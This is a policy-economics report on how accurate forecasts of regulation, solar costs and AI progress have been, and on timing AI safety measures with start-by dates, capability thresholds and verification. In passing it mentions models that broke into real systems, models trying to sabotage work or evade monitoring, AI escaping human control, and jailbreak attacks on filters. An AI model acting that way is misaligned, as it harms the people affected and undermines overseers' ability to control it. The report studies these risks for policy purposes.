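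Both of Gan's papers use one group's figures of 18 months at full speed and a year for China to catch up, so the papers can't serve as independent evidence for each other. They are new working papers, dated November 2026, and other economists have had little time to examine them. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. A reader can verify the feasibility test with a pocket calculator, but the simulated probabilities are much harder to check.

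Some results change little when the assumptions change. If the transition takes 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls only from 0.57 to 0.50, and cooperation between the two countries lasts 19.1 months instead of 18.9. Customers' loss of services changes far more. Learning first would take away 43 percent of five years of services instead of 13 percent, because customers would wait 48 months for them.

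Measuring safety productivity is hard because the catastrophe in question has never happened. Researchers can only measure how much a safety technique reduces some visible failure, then argue that the risk of catastrophe falls in proportion. Anthropic's jailbreak filters offer a possible example. Their rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by the equivalent of roughly 10 percent a month over about a year, compared with the 8.3 percent Gan assumes.

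The similarity is a coincidence and provides little evidence about Gan's assumption. The filters protect against people who misuse a model, whereas Gan's catastrophe is a model that escapes human control. The final rate also came from a single discovered attack. A better measurement would count how often models try to sabotage work or evade monitoring, before and after a known amount of safety research. Researchers would then have to repeat the measurement on stronger models to see how much of the improvement lasts because, in Gan's example, learning first fails if half of the improvement is lost.

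Even a rough lower limit on productivity would be valuable. A regulator who knows only that productivity is at least 0.69 of Gan's value has to impose the full year of safety research and the 30 months without services. If the regulator knows it is at least equal to Gan's value, the developer can learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing while it builds stronger models. The loss of services falls from 13 to 4.1 percent of the five-year total, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 8 percent.

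## How accurate have the two kinds of forecast been?

Nobody can yet check Gan's results against events, but researchers have compared what US agencies expected their rules to cost with what companies later spent, and what climate modellers expected of solar power with what happened. For AI, they have only a few years of forecasts to check, mostly of test scores and revenue.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

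Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for environmental and workplace safety rules with both an official cost estimate made in advance and a detailed study of the cost afterwards. After consulting more than 50 experts, they found only 25. Eighteen were US federal rules, four came from California and three from other countries. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure was within the estimate's stated margin of error or within 25 percent of the estimate.

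| What the agency forecast | Overestimated | Accurate | Underestimated | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost for 14 and underestimated it for three.

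An estimate of total cost depends on both the cost per unit and the quantity, and errors in the two can cancel out. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million altogether. If 200 plants need the equipment and each pays $100,000, the total is exactly as predicted, although both estimates were off by a factor of two. Harrington and colleagues therefore separated the cost per unit from the quantity. Of the two main federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated the unit cost of three rules and underestimated that of four, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated three and underestimated two. Their totals were too high mainly because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected.

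Sometimes this happened because companies didn't comply. Industry spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than the agency had forecast, largely because many plants never met it. In other cases agencies misjudged what would happen without the rule. Analysts of the 1990 sulphur dioxide limits didn't account for about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have brought anyway. A rule's total cost can therefore be low because the rule itself changed little.

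Unexpected inventions also reduced costs. Engineers had assumed that scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gas, would catch 80 to 85 percent of it, but they typically caught about 95 percent. Power companies also found that they could burn a blend with 40 percent low-sulphur coal in older boilers, rather than the 5 percent analysts had expected. In one small case, officials expected a limit on a pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers changed their practices and three cows died.

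Agencies miss such savings partly because they have to show that companies can comply, so they price equipment that already exists. Some laws also call for a maximum cost instead of an average, and officials often soften a rule at the last minute without revising the estimate. Costs came in below forecasts most consistently when a rule let companies choose how to comply. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) reports that the EPA drew a similar lesson from reappraising a mercury rule, and adds that flexibility also helps companies cope with surprises.

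This record conflicts with Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the burden of AI rules. But Harrington and colleagues mostly compared spending on equipment and its operation, leaving out indirect costs such as discouraged investment, while Rinehart estimated hours of paperwork. In economy-wide models, the full social cost of environmental regulation is 30 to 50 percent above the direct cost, though Harrington and colleagues note that nobody has tested those models against real outcomes and perhaps nobody can.

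Agencies often overestimate benefits as well. Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where Harrington and colleagues worked, later reviewed more rules. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, reports in *Presume Much* that regulators overestimated the benefits of 10 out of the 22 rules by at least 25 percent, were about right on six and underestimated six.

Public construction projects tend to cost more than planned. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eight US cities whose officials grossly underestimated the cost of new rail lines and overestimated how many people would use them. Some planners do this deliberately to win approval, but overruns can also happen when estimates are honest. For example, two designs might each have a true cost of $100 million. Engineers independently estimate each at either $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability,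 so their estimates are right on average. A planner who picks the design with the lower estimate will see an $80 million estimate three times out of four. The average estimate for the chosen design is then $90 million, $10 million below its true cost.

Some AI safety measures, such as jailbreak filters, are like pollution controls in that a company can keep improving them. The computing overhead of Anthropic's filter fell from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent within a year. Other measures, such as a data centre that rival governments can both inspect, would be first-of-a-kind public projects, so their budgets are more likely to be too low.

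### Two timetables that slipped

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. It gave companies until August 2026 to meet its requirements for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and until August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law describes these requirements in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. Lawmakers left the details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an approved standard can presume compliance with the matching part of the law.

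The timetable therefore assumed that the standards would exist well before the duties began. The European Commission had asked for them by April 2025, which would have left companies about 15 months to redesign and test their systems. The standards bodies missed that date. Under the original timetable, companies would have had to comply before they knew what an inspector would accept. In July 2026, less than a week before the first duties were due, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to August 2028. This extended the first group of companies' preparation time from two years to three years and four months.

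Anthropic's old promise to pause training also depended on a forecast. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stricter safeguards as its models reached more dangerous levels of capability. The policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

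The policy's first forecast was accurate. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new version that it put the next level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, into use in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It had expected from the start that some measures at later levels would be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and help coordinate those measures by the time they became necessary.

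Anthropic gives three reasons why this didn't work. First, its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act. Second, governments moved slowly and put more weight on competitiveness and growth. Third, one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's view that its highest security level for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

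The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals, which the company will grade itself on, and adds a risk report every three to six months.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal view by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But it accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic replied in the post's online discussion that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. An outside forecaster who counted on the pledge would have been wrong within two and a half years. Yet Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer,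 after its models broke into real systems, so its abandonment of the pledge was also a poor predictor of what it would do in an emergency.

### How climate modellers misjudged solar power

Climate economists have used integrated assessment models for long enough to check some of the models' inputs against what happened. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections made with these models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6 percent, but it actually cost about $20.

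Part of the explanation is that modellers had set a minimum cost for solar power and limits on how fast it could spread. Creutzig and colleagues similarly found in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017) that modellers had consistently underestimated how much solar power people would install, because they allowed too little for technological learning and government support.

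These two errors reinforce each other. The cost of solar panels falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. At 20%, three doublings reduce a cost of $100 to $51, while seven reduce it to $21. A modeller who expects slow growth therefore also predicts expensive panels, which leads to few installations in a model that selects the cheapest energy. In DICE, the climate model described earlier, modellers make this kind of mistake if they set θ₁, the overall cost of cutting emissions, too high.

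Modellers could check solar costs within ten years, but Robert Pindyck criticised inputs that are harder to check. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that the damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were of very little use for assessing a climate catastrophe, the possibility that matters most for the value of cutting emissions. He also thought their precise results gave a false impression of knowledge.

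Some modellers, including John Weyant, have replied that the models are more useful for comparing policies and understanding how the economy, energy and climate interact than for producing one exact number. That is reasonable, but it also means governments should be careful about basing a tax on the exact number. Others point to better data, which now let economists estimate some of the damage from moderate warming by studying the effects of past weather. This partly answers Pindyck's criticism, but it helps much less with catastrophes, for which there is little or no past experience.

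Catastrophe is central to the AI models, so Pindyck's objection applies more strongly to them. In one case, replacing Growiec and Prettner's way of valuing life with Lashkari's raised the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.001 percent to 8 percent. We could not learn which method is right by observing AI systems.

Climate researchers have since begun to check whether the models' scenarios could happen. In *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (2021), Brutschin and colleagues chose 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, social and institutional obstacles, such as how quickly a scenario closes coal plants. They compared each indicator with a threshold based on earlier research and flagged the decades in which a scenario exceeded it. Much of the concern came from institutional obstacles, such as governments too weak to carry out the necessary policies,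 which the models often leave out.

Economists could do the same for AI. Gan's policy of learning first would probably fail a test of economic feasibility because it involves 30 months without customers. To test institutional feasibility, economists would ask which agency could enforce the policy and how long it would take to set up.

### The short record for AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher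 than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off.

Its later expert panel made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

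The jump was smaller in absolute terms than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14 percent was about two problems, and their forecast for 2030 was five. They were still off by four years, but with so few problems, a few lucky solutions could change the score a lot.

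People who follow AI closely have been better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, compared 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Most had joined through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

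| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

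The forecasters underestimated revenue even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even the forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion from that starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters also expected far more public concern than there was.

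The most detailed forecast with a public grade is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence the same year. Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. It was not quite a prediction, though its timing was close to the lead author's median when they began writing.

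In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The scenario predicted that the best score on the test of fixing software faults would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

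Another grade depends on whether progress is compared with the forecasting model or with the published curve, which was drawn incorrectly. The research organisation METR measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete reliably. Progress on this measure was 4 percent faster than in a typical model run that matched the scenario's timing, but a third slower than on the published curve.

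By August 2026, the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) left out the older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the higher figure doesn't prove that progress sped up. The group listed two clear misses. Public attention had grown much less than they expected, at least in the survey they used, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. The model behind the original scenario gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders. Lifland chose 2030 to adjust for possible flaws in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks like the better estimate.

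Even people who frequently update their forecasts can fall behind. In mid-January 2026, one forecaster predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March the forecast already looked too cautious, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Scott Alexander reviewed two of the older long-run models of AI, by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, in a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the real rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a study of an old image-recognition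 task on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements, and she had said she was less sure of this input than of any other.

GATE is too recent for a full test, and its best-known forecast, 23 percent growth in 2027, can't be checked until that year is over. World output grew by only about 3 percent in 2025, so growth would have to rise more than sevenfold in two years. A miss would be only weak evidence against GATE's equations, because the world invested far less than the model's planner would have. A better test would be to enter actual investment for 2025 and 2026 into the model and compare the growth it predicts with the national accounts.

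### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast a technology would improve or become cheaper. Regulators did so with scrubbers, climate modellers with solar power, Cotra and Davidson with algorithms, and most experts with AI test scores. Forecasters have more often overestimated how fast institutions and the public would respond. The EU expected its standards earlier than they arrived, Anthropic hoped for government coordination that didn't come, and *AI 2027* overestimated the response from both China and the public.

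There are exceptions on both sides. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of technical progress as well, and the technologies that OSHA expected to reduce lead exposure in smelters never arrived. Customers bought AI services much faster than almost anyone predicted. The direction of the error also depends on the forecaster, since a median expert and a group that expects superintelligence within a few years start from very different positions. The cases here are few, and researchers are more likely to write about a large error than an accurate forecast.

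If the pattern holds for AI, dangerous capabilities would arrive earlier than the median expert expects, and safeguards later than planned. This matters most for measures that require governments to cooperate. The time from the start of the EU's law until its first group of duties takes effect will be 67 percent longer than scheduled. If installing the reporting device on AI chips in the earlier example also took 67 percent longer, it would take five years instead of three. With the invented hazard of 2 percent a year before installation and 1 percent after, the probability of a catastrophe over ten years would rise from 12.2 to 13.9 percent.

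The records from pollution and energy are imperfect guides to AI for two reasons. First, solar panels became cheaper as factories made enormous numbers of nearly identical units. Chip features and software filters may become cheaper in a similar way, but treaties and inspection agencies will not. Second, a scrubber that catches 95 percent of sulphur dioxide this year will probably do so next year, whereas people who attack a jailbreak filter look for new ways around it, so keeping it effective may require constant spending.

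Inspectors can measure chimney emissions, so Harrington and colleagues could tell when a rule had cost little because it had achieved little. For most AI safety measures, nobody can measure the reduction in risk, and a developer could report low compliance costs for a safeguard that barely works. A reader of the *AI 2027* grades raised a similar problem, that the claim that a model is aligned, unlike test scores and revenue, can't be graded until something goes wrong.

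Hazard rates are the hardest forecasts to score. Suppose one economist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year and another at 5 percent. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9 percent on the first view and about 95 percent on the second, so it is little evidence for either view. After ten such years, the probabilities are 99 and 61 percent. Someone who initially thought the two economists equally likely to be right would then give the second a 38 percent chance of being right.

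## Which policy decisions can each kind of assessment support?

Governments have to pass budgets and laws years before they can find out which economist was right about the hazard rate. Some of their decisions depend mostly on engineering facts that people can check today, while others depend on long-run quantities that nobody has measured.

| Decision | Assessment that helps most | What that assessment can't show | Mistake from using only the other kind |
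|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a research budget | Long-run model | Which projects would work, and who could do them | Funding only what is ready and cheap, however large the risk |
| Mandating a safeguard now | Near-term assessment | How much the safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe | Requiring something that developers can't supply |
| Fixing the date a rule takes effect | Near-term assessment, for the lead time | When the danger will arrive | Choosing a date by which nobody can comply |
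| Preparing the means to slow development | Near-term assessment | Whether anyone will need them | Assuming that the means will exist when the time comes |
| Using them | Long-run model | Whether rivals would comply, and whether anyone could tell | Slowing down because it is easy, or refusing because it is hard |

A legislature can often set a research budget without a precise long-run estimate. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1 percent, a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth up to $34 billion a year to the United States. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and $80 million a year for a network to detect new pathogens early. Together these requests come to about half a percent of the $34 billion, so the budget decision depends little on the exact upper limit.

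The supply of researchers matters more. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. At the $400,000 each assumed earlier, employing all of them would cost $20 million a year. A legislature that gave the field $1 billion next year based on a long-run model would waste most of it, but one that considered only what the field can absorb today might keep it at 50 people indefinitely.

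Near-term assessment helps identify a version of a mandate that developers can obey. IFP reports that well-resourced states can already steal the weights of the best models and that developers can't stop them. No commercial AI data centre is close to the highest security level, so developers couldn't yet obey a rule requiring it everywhere, even if a long-run model supported one. Building a single secure facility is more realistic. RAND estimates that a small one for running models would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million, without a research breakthrough. The government could build one and let developers move their most dangerous models into it. These estimates don't measure how much the facility would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

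### The start-by date

Officials can set the date a rule takes effect by working out a start-by date, the latest that work on a safety measure can begin and still finish in time. This is the date people need the measure minus its lead time.

Forecasts of when people will need a safety measure differ widely. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected general AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive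 in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The table gives the start-by date for a measure with a two-year lead time.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2025 |
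| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2026 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, 2026 | General AI | 2050 | 2048 |

These are different milestones, so the forecasts disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2050 suggests. Under the institute's definition, general AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an automated coder only has to write software. One person could expect an automated coder in 2030 and general AI in 2050 without contradiction. Officials therefore have to decide which milestone matters for each measure. For example, a limit on AI research has to be ready before AI does most of the research, which could be long before AI can do every office job.

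The forecasts also change quickly. In the three months before the April update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In January, an official who relied on Kokotajlo's forecast would have had nearly two years left in which to begin, but by April only two or three months. The November change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

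The median date of a forecast makes a poor deadline, even if the forecast is correct, because a measure that is ready on that date has a 50 percent chance of being late. To estimate how that chance changes with the start date, an official needs the forecaster's whole distribution. The AI Futures Project reports that in August Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The table below uses a constant hazard rate to fill in the years between. It also uses a constant rate for general AI, set so that the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent in mid-2050.

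| Work starts | Measure ready | Chance of being late for an automated coder | Chance of being late for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2029 | 48% | 7% |
| January 2028 | January 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| January 2029 | January 2031 | 65% | 12% |

Delaying the start from January 2027 to January 2028 raises the chance of being late by about 12 percentage points on one forecast and about 3 on the other. To keep the chance of being late for an automated coder to 20 percent, a project would have had to start around mid-2025. If the work overran by 67 percent, as the preparation for the EU's first high-risk duties did, a project that started in January 2027 would finish in May 2030, and its chance of being late would rise from 48 to 62 percent.

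Halstead's August figures are now probably too low, since he is one of the authors who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a measure that takes two years and starts now will finish too late for that milestone. Governments would have to rely on measures that take only months, or slow AI development to gain time for longer ones. All the AI Futures forecasts from August onwards assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the start-by dates later.

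### Preparing to slow down, and slowing down

A government can prepare the means to slow AI development without having decided to use them. To decide whether to prepare them, it needs to know what each tool would cost and how long it would take to prepare, and it needs some reason to think that a slowdown might one day be worthwhile.

Suppose that starting a year earlier costs one extra year of the testing centre's budget, or $84 million. If a year's delay would raise the chance of being late by about 12 percentage points, the early start breaks even when having the tools on time is worth about $670 million. If the delay would raise the chance by about 3 points, the break-even value is about $3.2 billion. At $10 million per life, that is equivalent to avoiding 320 expected deaths, or lowering the chance that everyone in the United States dies by about one in a million. People who expect general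 AI decades from now could therefore agree to start preparing, provided they believe that having the tools on time would reduce the risk by at least this much.

The decision to slow down depends much more on the long-run models, because slowing down could mean giving up an enormous amount of growth. Officials can use these models to identify which inputs they should try to measure, such as how fast safety research lowers the hazard. They can't use them to set a date for a pause, because the best delay ranges from zero to more than a century depending on the inputs.

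Officials can use a near-term assessment to judge whether anyone could check that rivals had also slowed AI development. If they relied on it alone, they would favour whichever slowdown was easiest to arrange. A short pause by one company is cheap and simple, but it may delay the danger by only a few days. Officials could also reject an international slowdown because inspectors lack the tools today, even though a few years of work might provide them.

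### Measures worth taking under most forecasts

Governments can begin with measures that they would be unlikely to regret whichever forecast turned out to be right. IFP's 23 recommendations are an attempt to list them. In the report behind them, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose five criteria for choosing a measure:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
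- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

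The testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), easily meets the third criterion because the government already needs people who can test AI for cyber and biological dangers. The $84 million would pay for 184 staff and everything they use, or about $457,000 per person. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested a similar budget of $50–100 million. IFP considers $84 million a minimum, and thinks the centre's independence and access to senior officials matter more than its size. IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside AI companies.

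In the verification programme, a consortium led by CAISI and the industry would decide what inspectors should be able to check and by when. It would then give researchers access to hardware, which is a major bottleneck. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions.

Prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as inferring what a data centre's chips are doing from its power use, despite the owner's attempts to hide it. IFP cites the precedent of industry-funded prizes for faster cryptographic proofs, which paid out more than $4 million. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold.

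In a larger contest, each team would run its own small cluster and make mock agreements with the others, such as a promise not to train new models. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that no contest could field attackers as capable as a major state's. In the last stage, intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks in a pilot data centre that combines the components.

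IFP wants this work to start before any agreement exists because today's tools are crude. A reliable international deal would now require mass inspections or the closure of data centres, so pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it". Better tools would let governments restrict the most dangerous research and leave other uses alone. They would also have other benefits, such as letting companies prove to each other that they had kept data on dangerous viruses out of training.

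Some other recommendations are harder to call low-regret. IFP wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, more electricity for data centres and faster construction. It estimates that the American lead is about eight months and that the right policies might extend it to more than two years, which developers could use to work on safety. That argument depends on developers using the lead in this way. Someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of American development would regret making it faster, and someone who hopes for a treaty with China might regret the export controls.

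### Rules that start at a capability threshold

People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if it does. A threshold rule takes effect only if AI reaches a stated capability, so a sceptic who expects AI never to reach it gives up little by accepting the rule.

IFP gives examples of thresholds but does not propose adopting them. They include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and the use of AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with inexpensive equipment. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving computing power and staff from automated AI research to safety research, society's defences and the wider use of existing AI.

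The threshold has to leave enough time to respond. IFP estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. If a safeguard takes ten months to install after the trigger, capabilities will double twice in the meantime, so the threshold must be no higher than 1/4 of the dangerous level. With a two-year lead time, it must be no higher than about 1/28 of that level, or less than 1/700 if progress became twice as fast. AI may already have passed a threshold that low. If a government prepared in advance, it could shorten the response to four months and, with a five-month doubling time, set the threshold at 57 percent of the dangerous level. IFP's biological example leaves no margin, because the weapon would already exist.

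Developers can also game a threshold. Many laws base theirs on the number of operations used in training, because it is easy to state and roughly tracks both a model's ability and its developer's wealth. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* reports that the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, while California's transparency law applies above 10²⁶. Training at the higher threshold cost about $100 million when it was proposed in 2023, but the price has been falling. Newer reasoning models also gain ability from computation after training, so a developer could stay below the limit and still have a very capable system.

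A law can combine a computing threshold with a cost threshold. California's vetoed bill of 2024 would initially have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost threshold helps keep small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but a capable model below either limit is exempt too. Some lawyers would instead regulate any company whose total spending on AI research or computing exceeds a threshold. A developer couldn't avoid this rule by dividing its work among several models, but a small company with a dangerous specialised model would still be exempt.

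Capability thresholds avoid these problems but are harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR on her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic. From her reading of their report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research, but it had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders could not fully check the conclusion. If government testers had the same access as METR, a company could not withhold the decisive evidence from the people enforcing the rule.

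### Rules that start when compliance is cheap

A legislature can also pass a rule now and delay its start until AI can do most of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* calls this an automatability trigger and gives sample wording for a hypothetical law. The law would fine anyone who exports, without permission, the weights of models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. "Greatly" means raising the chance of success by 50 percent or halving the cost, compared with having only the internet.

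The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed. The test could wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless models and miss at most 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would have to be available to every company on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model and produce a summary people could review. All these numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

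The price limit is the main advantage. $10,000 is 0.1 percent of the cost of training a $10 million model, so a small company could afford the test as well as a large one. Software companies would also know from such a law that there will be a market for these tests. Governments could speed up development by subsidising computing for the test developers or promising to buy a successful product.

The error limits are hard to satisfy. If 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models will be harmless. Human reviewers could handle 20 cases. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, someone would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a single miss. Those models don't exist, and creating them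 would itself be dangerous. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but one who insisted on this standard might never let the law take effect. The paper also warns that someone could use the automated test to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

Even according to the paper, the rule may start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the compliance tools do. A legislature could reduce this problem by having the law take effect when compliance becomes cheap or when AI crosses a capability threshold, whichever happens first. Companies would pay high compliance costs only if AI crossed the threshold before compliance became cheap.

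### The risks of preparing and of waiting

Opponents of early action worry that preparation will entrench bad rules. A regulation written for today's technology may protect dominant companies and discourage better approaches. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who advocate preparation, say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly.

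They reply that a government with no plan may do something worse after a scare. IFP points to proposals to ban new data centres, which would also hold back beneficial uses of AI. Fourteen states are considering moratoriums, and New York has paused permits for the largest new sites. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the opposition comes from people who don't want a data centre near their homes, and better verification would not change their minds. The reply is stronger for measures that commit nobody to anything, such as IFP's proposal that CAISI write voluntary guidelines for a sudden jump in capabilities, so that companies and the government have thought through a response. It is weaker for tools that let a government restrict computing, because a later government could misuse them.

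Waiting for better evidence avoids premature rules, but the evidence may come too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it while there is still time to act. The start-by date is the deadline for that evidence. On Kokotajlo's April forecast, evidence that arrived after mid-2026 would be too late for a measure that takes two years.

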